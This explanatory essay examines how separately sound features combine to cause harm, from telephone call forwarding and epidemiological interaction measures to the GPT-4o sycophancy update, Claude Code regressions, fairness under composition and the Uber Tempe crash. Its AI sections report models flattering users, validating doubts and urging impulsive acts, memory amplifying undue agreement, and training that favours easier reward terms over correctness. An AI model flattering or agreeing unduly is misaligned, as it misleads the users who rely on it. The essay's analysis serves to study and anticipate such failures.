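# How the features of AI systems interact to cause harm, and how reviewers can anticipate it

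## What it means for features to cause harm together

AI products, like other software, can harm people through the way their features interact with each other and with ordinary use, even when each feature works as its designers intended. Engineers and social scientists have studied harm of this kind since at least the 1980s, mostly in nuclear plants, aircraft and telephone networks.

The telephone network gives the simplest example. Call screening lets a subscriber block outgoing calls to chosen numbers, and parents use it to limit what their children can dial. Call forwarding sends calls for one telephone to another. Both features work, but *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements* (Bredereke, 2002) explains how a teenager whose telephone has both can defeat the screening. The teenager sets the blocked number as the forwarding target and then calls home. The screening feature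 checks the number dialled, which is not blocked, and lets the call through. The forwarding feature then connects the call to the number the parents blocked.

Running forwarding first would fix this by making screening check the final destination, but it would cause another problem. Suppose a subscriber who has blocked all long-distance calls goes to stay with a friend in a neighbouring town and forwards all calls there. The screening feature would then block every incoming call. According to Bredereke, the problem arises because forwarding changes what "the person called" means, and the designers of screening relied on the older meaning.

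The two features can belong to different customers. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) describes a subscriber who bars calls to a certain number, then calls a second subscriber whose line is busy and forwards calls to that number. Someone who checked either account alone would find nothing wrong.

### Features, hazards and harms

Pamela Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, defines a feature as "an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose". For AI products, the definition has to be slightly broader, covering how a product is set up as well as what it does. Features in this sense include a chatbot's memory of past conversations, the reward signal used in its training, a default setting, and the threshold at which a hospital system raises an alert.

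Harm means damage to people, their rights or their interests. Hazard analysts, who search a design for dangers before anything has gone wrong, call an unacceptable outcome a loss. One of Zave's cases shows how two ordinary e-mail features can cause harm together. Bob writes to Alice through a remailer, a service that hides his real e-mail address. He also switches on an automatic holiday reply. When Alice writes to him, the remailer passes her message to his real address, and the automatic reply goes out from that address. Alice learns who Bob is, even though both features worked as intended.

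Zave insists that not every interaction is bad. For example, two features can make each other more useful when a doctor calls patients from home. One displays the doctor's professional number instead of the home number. When a patient calls back, the other routes the call to wherever the doctor is.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if conditions are bad enough, and it can exist for years without hurting anyone. A gas release at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, the US government then searched its records and found 17 releases in the United States in 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. Those releases lacked the other conditions for a catastrophe, such as wind in a dangerous direction and a nearby population with no warning. A clean record is therefore weak evidence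 that a product has no hazards.

Those other conditions often lie outside the technology, which is why safety researchers speak of a sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, organisations and rules involved in building, using and governing it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) defines an "AI system" in this wide sense, including data pipelines, user interfaces, review procedures, purchasing practices and staff incentives. One of its examples is a model that American health providers used to pick out patients for extra care. The developers used the past cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because of inequalities in American society, less money is spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how much care they needed. If spending had tracked illness equally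 well for everyone, the same design choice would not have produced that gap.

A causal chain is the sequence of events and conditions that leads from a feature to a harm. It may branch, rejoin or loop back on itself. An emergent property is one that a whole system has because of how its parts interact, and that no part has alone. The loophole in the telephone network is an example, because neither screening nor forwarding creates it on its own.

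*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour more narrowly, as behaviour that nobody can deduce or explain from the behaviour of the single components. That definition is too narrow for most of the cases that matter here. Anyone who reads the descriptions of call screening and call forwarding together can work out the teenager's trick. But someone has to read them together, and Calder and colleagues note that developers usually build and test features in isolation.

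### Measuring an interaction

In epidemiology, the study of the causes of disease in populations, two or more factors interact causally when the effect of one on the harm depends on whether the others are present. This meaning is tighter than the everyday one, and it applies to products with little change. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (Kowall, Stang and Rathmann, 2025) gives the example of drink-driving. Driving and drunkenness each carry only a small risk of a traffic accident on their own, but the risk rises dramatically when someone combines them.

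In a hypothetical example, a company randomly assigns users to four groups, which get only feature A, only feature B, both, or neither. It then counts how many users per 10,000 in each group come to harm.

| Harmed users per 10,000 | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 1 | 3 |
| With A | 2 | 20 |

Among users with neither feature, 1 in 10,000 comes to harm. Feature A alone adds 1 harm per 10,000 users, and feature B alone adds 2. If the features did not interact, we would expect 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 harms per 10,000 users with both. The actual number is 20, and the excess of 16 is 80% of all the harm in that group. A reviewer (anyone who examines a product for possible harm, inside or outside the company) who tested each feature alone would see rates of 2 and 3 in 10,000 and might reasonably pass both.

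Epidemiologists often know only how many times higher one group's risk is than another's. For that situation they have a formula for the relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI:

RERI = RR11 − RR10 − RR01 + 1

Each RR is a risk ratio, the risk in one group divided by the risk in the group with neither factor. RR11 is for the group with both factors, RR10 for the group with only the first and RR01 for the group with only the second. An RERI of zero means that the combined effect is the sum of the separate effects. In the example the ratios are 20, 2 and 3, so RERI is 20 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 16, an excess risk 16 times the baseline. Dividing RERI by RR11 gives the 80% again.

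In real data, a combination can be much worse than expected on the additive scale and milder than expected on the multiplicative scale. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) works through a study of lung cancer among people exposed to tobacco smoke, asbestos, both or neither. Per 10,000 people, the risks were 11 with neither, 67 with asbestos only, 95 with smoking only and 450 with both. If the effects added, the risk with both would have been 151, so the excess is 299 and RERI is about 27. Smoking alone raised the risk about 8.6 times and asbestos alone about 6.1 times. If the effects multiplied, people with both would have had about 53 times the baseline risk, but they had about 41 times.

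This is more than a curiosity. VanderWeele and Knol point out that whenever two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. So the bare claim that two features "interact" conveys almost nothing until someone names the scale. For judging harm the additive scale is usually the right one, because it counts people. In the asbestos study it gives the correct advice, which is to clear asbestos from the homes of smokers first, since that saves more lives. The ratios suggest the opposite. (The invented features pass either way, since multiplication predicts only 6 harms against the 20 observed.)

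The random assignment in the example also matters. Suppose the company had let users choose their features and then looked through its logs. People who switch on both might be the heaviest users, or the most isolated, and that might explain the excess. VanderWeele and Knol give the case of a randomised housing programme for homeless adults that turns out to help most among those with jobs. Employment may only be a sign of better mental health, in which case finding jobs for the others would not make the programme work any better for them. A pattern like this still identifies who is most affected, and epidemiologists call it effect modification. To claim causal interaction, researchers also have to rule out such hidden differences for both factors, most reliably by assigning both at random.

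### Causes that are only sufficient together

The table gives averages, which do not explain why one user came to harm and another did not. To explain individual cases, epidemiologists use a model that Kenneth Rothman published in 1976. In his terms, as *Educational note* summarises them, a sufficient cause inevitably produces the effect and is typically a combination of several component causes. No component can produce the effect alone, and each is needed to complete the mechanism, as *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* puts it. Epidemiologists often draw the combination as a pie with one slice per component. *The causal pie model* uses Rothman's example of the lights in a house, which shine when a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a grid and a power source are all present and go out if any one is missing.

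The same outcome can have several different pies. In the invented table, users with neither feature are occasionally harmed, so at least one pie contains neither A nor B. The pie that contains both must have other slices too, because 9,980 of every 10,000 users with both features are not harmed. Those slices might be a user's state of mind, an operator who was not watching, or a missing rule. Much of the work of anticipating a harm is identifying these other slices. Removing any one slice is enough to stop that pie from causing harm.

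Data can sometimes show that such a joint pie exists, even though nobody can observe the same user both with and without a feature. VanderWeele and Knol give a test that works even if a feature protects some users and harms others, provided that hidden differences between the groups have been ruled out. The test subtracts the two single-factor risks from the risk with both factors. If the result is above zero, some people would be harmed with both factors but not with either one alone. The invented table gives 20 − 2 − 3 = 15, so there are at least 15 such users in every 10,000. A result of zero or below doesn't settle whether such users exist.

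The pies make it awkward to divide blame. Among users who have both features, removing A would prevent 17 of their 20 harms and removing B would prevent 18, which adds up to 35, more than the total number of harms.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, applies the same logic to AI agents, programs that use software tools to carry out tasks. In the central proof, one agent has capability *u*1, another has capability *u*2, and a rule of the system makes a forbidden outcome *f* available to whoever holds both. Neither agent can reach *f* alone, so each passes a separate check, but together they can reach it. Spera concedes that the underlying mathematics is old and that security researchers have known for decades how people gain forbidden access by combining permissions. The proof establishes that checking agents separately, however carefully, cannot rule out forbidden outcomes that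 they can reach together.

Spera also looked at 900 recorded runs of multi-tool tasks from public benchmarks, and 42.6% of them contained a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. These were benchmark tasks and not accidents. The figure is good evidence that joint conditions are common in systems of this kind, and it gives no indication of how often they end in harm. (Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and the method is the subject of a provisional patent.)

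### Addition and chains

Two other patterns are easy to mistake for interaction. One is the addition of separate harms. If users with both features in the invented table had suffered 4 harms instead of 20, they would still have been worse off than anyone else, at four times the baseline rate. But the pairing would have added no harm beyond what A and B cause separately, so the company could repair each feature on its own, in any order, without studying the two together.

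The other is a simple chain, in which one event triggers the next. For example, a software update might reset users' profiles from private to public, exposing some people to stalkers. Suppose 20 in 10,000 users with public profiles come to harm, however the profiles became public, compared with 1 in 10,000 users with private profiles. If the privacy setting is held fixed, the update makes no difference: the rate per 10,000 is 20 for public profiles and 1 for private ones, with or without the update. The excess due to interaction is therefore 20 − 1 − 20 + 1 = 0. The update matters only because it makes profiles public, so locking the privacy setting would solve the problem completely.

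A counterfactual test distinguishes these patterns by changing one factor while holding the others fixed, to see whether the outcome changes. Real cases tend to mix the patterns. The teenager's call is a chain because one step follows another in time, but the chain also requires both features. The same is true of Bob's holiday reply.

### Accidents with no single culprit

Much of the thinking about harm from combinations goes back to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the accident, found no coherent theory of accidents in engineering or social science, and tried to develop one in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

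According to *Accidents, Normal*, four things failed at Three Mile Island. Three of them had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators would have easily handled any one of these failures alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and more than half of the core melted.

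Perrow held that accidents like this are inevitable, and in that sense "normal", in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, the parts connect in so many ways, such as through shared components or feedback loops, that small failures can combine in ways that no designer foresaw and no training covered. Tight coupling means that a process, once started, must finish within a certain period, with few substitutes and little room for delay, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. When part of it fails, the rest may follow, but everyone understands what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so odd things happen there all the time, but someone can usually find a replacement teacher or reverse a bad decision.

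The theory explains fewer accidents than its fame suggests. *Accidents, Normal* describes accidents from ordinary component failure as far more common than the kind the theory covers, and it attributes the Bhopal release, the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to large, avoidable mistakes. Kroll and colleagues likewise complain that people treat such disasters as freak interactions when closer examination shows that the organisations knew of the risks and did not act on them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) offers a second reading even of Three Mile Island, stressing the years of minor anomalies beforehand, which staff handled with improvised workarounds that became standard practice. A reviewer who cannot find a broken part should therefore not assume that nobody could have known of the risk.

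In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) make the more damaging objection that Perrow's ratings of whole industries by complexity and coupling do not match their accident records. Perrow rated nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, and therefore dangerous, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he rated fairly low, has always been dangerous. Perrow had admitted that his ratings might partly derive from the accident records they were supposed to explain. Leveson and colleagues add that engineers choose how tightly to couple a system. For example, air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft well apart.

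This criticism seems right, and it leaves Perrow's two conditions useful as questions to ask about a particular design, but not as a verdict on a whole technology. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly argues that anyone applying Perrow to an AI deployment first has to describe the interactions in it.

Leveson and colleagues also go further than Perrow, whose accidents still begin with a failure, and argue that accidents can happen when nothing fails. As the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, descended towards Mars, its legs unfolded and gave off spurious signals, as legs of that type normally do. The software's engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines and the craft crashed. The legs, the software and the engines had all met their specifications.

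Human decisions can combine in the same way. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, different people made decisions about the ferry's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision seemed sensible to the person who made it, but none of these people knew how their choices would interact with the others'.

Leveson and colleagues conclude that reliability and safety are different properties. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses, and only a whole system can be safe or unsafe. Leveson's accident model, which treats safety as a control problem, builds on this distinction.

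Kroll and colleagues think that AI developers routinely blur the distinction between a component and the whole system. A model's score on a test of bias, robustness or alignment describes only a component, so a good score is necessary but not enough. Machine learning adds another complication, which *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) illustrates with a system that writes captions for photographs. One model lists the objects in the picture, a second composes sentences from the list, and a third picks the best sentence. For a photograph of a teddy bear on a keyboard, the first model wrongly reported a computer, and the caption put the bear on top of a computer. Researchers then corrected the list by hand to make the first model's output perfect. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear, although the corrected list did not include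 a person.

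## How separately approved changes combine inside one product

In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter its users and agree with them far too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said the cause may have been the combination of several changes, each of which had looked like an improvement when tested separately. A year later, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about its programming tool to three changes, most of which caused problems separately. The two cases look similar from the outside but need different fixes.

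### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update changed GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI had offered in ChatGPT since May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update like this often contains many small adjustments to the training process. Staff test the adjustments independently, combine them into one model, and evaluate that model for release. (The evaluation had no specific test for sycophancy, the name researchers give to flattery and undue agreement.)

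The adjustments that mattered most here were to reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI uses many signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The model's final behaviour depends on which signals the company includes and how heavily it weights each one.

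The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. For user feedback, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, and OpenAI thought this had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Staff had also seen cases in which memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on stored information about a user, made the effects of sycophancy worse, but they had no evidence that it broadly increases sycophancy. OpenAI did not explain how fresher data might have contributed.

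In an early assessment, OpenAI said each change "may have played a part in tipping the scales" when combined with the others. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It did not disclose what that signal measured or how much weight any signal had.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

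On 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, but on 2 May it blamed the combination of changes. Neither account describes an experiment in which OpenAI removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell whether the thumbs signal would have caused the trouble by itself. The case is good evidence that changes can pass separate tests and still produce a bad model, but weaker evidence that the changes interacted in the strict sense.

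### How a primary reward can lose its hold

In a hypothetical example of how the changes could have combined, the primary reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering answer 0.6. A company wants to add two new signals, each of which gives the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering answer 0.8. Each new signal gets a weight of 0.3, which is subtracted from the primary reward's weight.

| Signals in use | Weight of primary reward | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
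|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Primary and one new signal | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Primary and both new signals | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

When the company tests either new signal alone, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, against 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66 for the flattering answer. With both signals, the candid answer scores 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70 and the flattering one scores 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.72, so training now favours flattery.

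The two signals don't interact in their effect on the scores. Candour's lead starts at 0.40, and each signal reduces it by 0.21, whether or not the other is present. They interact only in their effect on which answer wins, because either signal alone leaves candour ahead, but both together put it behind. As with the asbestos figures, whether there is an interaction depends on the scale. A reviewer who records how much each change shrinks the lead, and not just whether candour still wins, could predict the reversal before anyone merges the changes.

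The number of changes matters less than whether their weight is taken from the primary reward. In this example, flattery scores higher than candour when the new signals hold more than about 57% of the total weight, so a single new signal with a weight of 0.6 would do the same harm. If the company had left the primary reward at 1.0 and added both signals at 0.3 each, candour would have scored 1.30 and flattery 1.08.

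Real training is less tidy, because the scores vary from one response to the next. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, analyse the common practice of adding rewards together. They work with advantages. In a widely used training method, a response's advantage measures how much better or worse it scored than the other responses to the same prompt. The usual sum is

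A_sum = A_pri + α × A_aux

where A_pri is the advantage on the primary objective, A_aux is the advantage on an auxiliary one, and α sets the auxiliary objective's influence. If the two have opposite signs and α × |A_aux| is larger than |A_pri|, the total gets the wrong sign. Training then reinforces a response that the primary objective counts against. Yuan and colleagues call this advantage priority inversion.

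The invented example fits the formula. The candid answer scores 0.2 above the two answers' average on the primary reward and 0.15 below their average on each new signal. With one new signal, α is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, and the opposing pull is about 0.06, which is too small to overturn the 0.2 advantage. With both signals, α is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and the pull is 0.225, which is large enough to overturn it.

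Lowering α makes inversions rarer, but Yuan and colleagues point out that it cannot rule them out while the sizes of the advantages vary. In experiments on mathematical problems in *GDPO* (2026), models trained for both correct answers and short ones often maximised the easier objective at the expense of the harder one, and changing the weights also did not reliably restore the intended priority. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training AI agents, describes a weighted sum in which correctness was one of five terms. The other terms rewarded behaviour such as using tools sparingly, and a model could often earn those points more easily than it could get the answer right.

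One remedy is a gate, which counts the auxiliary signals only for responses that score well enough on the primary objective. If the gate in the invented example required a primary score of 0.8, the flattering answer would get nothing from the new signals and lose 0.24 to 0.70. But a gate discards information about which failing responses are better than others. Yuan and colleagues instead shrink a conflicting auxiliary signal smoothly, so that it can weaken the primary preference but never reverse it. In their experiments, this gave the best results on the primary objective across several models and domains. For both remedies, someone must decide beforehand which objective should take priority and choose a primary reward that actually scores candour above flattery.

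Behaviour that a company rewards in one setting can also spread to others for which it never approved the reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, but a harmful habit could spread in the same way. ChatGPT offered an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward for its playful style happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. During training, though, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI thinks that later training spread the habit by reusing the model's own responses as examples. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training data for GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting.

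### What later studies found about feedback and memory

OpenAI wrote that user feedback can "sometimes" favour agreeable answers, and newer research found that this preference varies between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgements about AI responses and distinguished warranted agreement from agreement with claims that called for correction. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the response they prefer, users chose the more agreeable response in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap was 10.6 points in a collection of judgements by paid crowdworkers, and only 1.5 points in one that recruited people from five countries to study differences in values.

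The differences were larger for invalid claims about moral or personal matters. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while the five-country group slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Of the three collections, Chatbot Arena seems closest to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, because its votes also come from users saying what they like. So a thumbs signal could well have made GPT-4o more flattering, particularly in conversations about personal conflicts. But this part of the study examined judgements without training a model on them.

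A reward can also encourage undue agreement without any users voting for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had one AI model write scoring guides for desirable values such as supportiveness, and had another score responses by those guides during training. The guide for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble and trained a small model on each, once with a guide promoting the value and once with a guide promoting its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, undue agreement averaged 39.88% with the promoting guides and 36.93% with the opposing ones, a gap of 2.95 points, up from 0.34 after ten steps. The effect is small, and the choice of values probably exaggerates it, but it appeared for all 20 values.

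Evidence on memory now departs further from OpenAI's 2025 position. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students and tested how five models gave personal advice with and without that background. A memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. The effect of memory therefore depends on the model, so a company that finds a memory feature safe with one model has to test it again with the next.

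Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of an invented user directly before the question increased undue agreement in all 14 models they tested. The average increase was 6.97 points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A long conversation with the same invented user added about 1.7 points on its own, so simple addition predicts an increase of about 8.7 points with both. The actual increase was 3.5 points, less than with the profile alone, so a reviewer who assumed that two risky features must be worse than one would have been wrong. The conversation may have made the profile redundant, or it may have pushed the profile too far from the question to have much influence.

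The design of the memory system matters too. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a user holds a mistaken view. They then tested whether a model that had answered correctly without any background would switch to the user's error. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched in 5.7% of cases when it had the full conversation. With three commercial memory systems, which store short extracts instead, it switched in 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2% of cases. On science questions, the rates were below 4%.

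The researchers attributed most of the problem to the extraction step, which tended to keep the user's misconception and drop the context that corrected it. In one of the systems, Mem0, the results were almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake or challenged it. But if the user had accepted the correction, the rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Bensal and colleagues also found that storing a correct belief often led a model to fix its own mistake. A memory system of this kind makes a model follow the user, so whether it does harm depends on whether the user is right.

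There is now good evidence that memory often increases sycophancy in tests. But none of these studies tested the April 2025 update, and controlled tests with invented users don't measure how often ordinary users encounter the problem. OpenAI's caution about memory's role in that update is therefore still warranted.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing software with its Claude models. In March and April 2026 its users complained that it had become less intelligent, more forgetful or quicker to use up their allowance. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in the product, none of which altered the underlying models.

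| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts. More reasoning generally gives better results, but at high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model at medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, and Anthropic made medium the default. Users could switch back to high, and Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most kept the default. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change.

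Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history so that the model can refer back to why it made earlier edits. To make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour's break, Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, the program cleared it again on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw repetition and odd choices of tools. The missing reasoning also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits too soon.

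Anthropic added the length limits because Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy. The system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing found no loss of quality. After the complaints, engineers ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits.

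Of the three changes, only the length limits may have caused harm through a true interaction. Anthropic wrote that they had damaged coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". A full test of that claim would need four prompts: one with both the length limits and the other changes, one with only the length limits, one with only the other changes, and one with neither. Removing a line from the complete prompt compares only two of the four. It shows that the line does damage when the others are present, but not that it would be harmless without them. Anthropic may well be right about the combination, but the 3% figure does not prove it.

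The other two changes were independent faults that overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. Someone who resumed an old session at medium effort during that time would have had both problems at once, though Anthropic reported no sign that either made the other worse. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, but sessions kept losing their reasoning until it fixed that bug on 10 April. Both faults were gone by 16 April, so neither could have interacted with the length limits.

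When faults overlap like this, fixing one helps only the users affected by it. Because the changes reached different groups of users on different schedules, the overall effect looked like one broad and inconsistent decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes symptoms that varied with when people used the tool and which features they relied on. It also reports an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files, in which Claude had shifted from reading code before changing it towards editing straight away. The audit is consistent with Anthropic's three causes, but reviewers can't tell from a general decline how many faults produced it. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2025, when three separate infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's responses between August and early September, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

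An unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the reasoning bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers used. A separate internal experiment with message queues also made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. If it had reversed the display change before then, the bug would presumably have appeared in many more sessions, and the reversal would have looked like the cause.

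### Fair components and unfair systems

Better tests of each component would not always solve the problem. Spera's proof established this for AI agents and forbidden outcomes, and research on fairness had reached a similar result eight years earlier. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied classifiers, which are procedures that sort people, for instance into those who get a loan and those who don't. Their main definition of fairness requires similar people to have similar chances:

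|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v)

Here p_u and p_v are the chances that persons u and v get the good outcome, and D(u, v) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much they differ in ways relevant to the task. If two people are equally qualified for a job, D is 0 and they must have equal chances of seeing an advertisement for it.

Suppose an employer and a seller of household goods compete for a website's only advertising slot. Anna and Beth are equally qualified for the job, and the employer bids for each of them with probability 0.5, which is fair. The seller bids for Anna with probability 0.8 and for Beth with probability 0.2 because Anna is much more likely to be shopping for household goods, which is also fair by the standard that applies to those goods. If the seller always outbids the employer, Anna sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and Beth with probability 0.8 × 0.5 =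 0.4, so the system is unfair even though each advertiser bids fairly.

These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with non-trivial measures of similarity, there are fair classifiers that become unfair when they compete, whatever rule decides between them. Fairness in each part therefore cannot guarantee fairness in the whole, although some combinations of fair classifiers may still be fair.

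The combined system stays fair if the website can decide each task independently, for example by giving each advertiser its own slot. With only one slot, the website can first choose an advertiser at random, using the same odds for every visitor, and then let only that advertiser decide whether to bid. If each advertiser is equally likely to be chosen, Anna and Beth would each see the job advertisement with probability 0.25. However, the slot would stay empty more often, 35% of the time instead of 10% for Anna and 65% instead of 40% for Beth.

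Trying to fix the unfairness from inside one component can go wrong. Dwork and Ilvento describe an employer who notices that too few women see its advertisement and bids more for women. If the competing seller bids especially high for new mothers, the employer's extra money reaches mainly women without young children. The totals for men and women may then match while mothers still miss out, and the employer may not be allowed to collect the information that would reveal this.

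The same problem arises when people need only one success out of several attempts, as with college applications. Suppose two students' qualifications differ by 0.49, and each of two colleges admits the stronger student with probability 0.5 and the weaker one with probability 0.01. Each college just meets the definition. But the chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 for the stronger student and 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02 for the weaker one. The gap is 0.73, well above the permitted 0.49.

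Dwork and Ilvento prove that this cannot happen if both colleges are fair and each gives every applicant at least an even chance. For example, if two applicants have chances of 0.99 and 0.5 at each college, the gap between their chances of getting at least one offer shrinks from 0.49 to about 0.25 when they apply to both. The guarantee also covers adding another fair college to a larger group that is already fair as a whole, provided that everyone has at least an even chance of an offer from the group and at least an even chance of one from the new college. It does not apply when people need every decision to go their way, such as winning a place and also getting financial aid. If two people have chances of 0.9 and 0.5 on each decision, a gap of 0.4, their chances of getting both are 0.81 and 0.25, a gap of 0.56.

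## How users, operators and institutions complete the chain

A wrong prediction or a flattering answer does no damage until somebody acts on it, or fails to act because they trusted it. The people and organisations around a product therefore supply many links in the causal chain, sometimes including the easiest to break.

The evidence for the best-known cases varies a lot in quality. Investigators reconstructed a fatal crash in Arizona almost second by second, and several official inquiries examined a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits. But many claims about chatbots and mental illness are still allegations in court.

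### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. An employee, whom Uber called the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents like this without assigning legal blame. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. A driver who braked fully within the next 3.5 seconds could have stopped before hitting her.

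The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" several times, then between "bicycle" and "unknown object". Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build up a new record, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there normally would. None of its predictions put her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the impact.

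The unstable labels and the discarded track interacted, and each would have mattered less without the other. The software also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk. Uber knew that people crossed in such places, because it trained its operators to watch for them.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then, avoiding the collision required harder braking than the software's design allowed. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so they programmed a one-second pause in which the software held back the brakes while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. No alert sounded when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not to reduce its severity. With 0.2 seconds left, it therefore sounded an alarm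 and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

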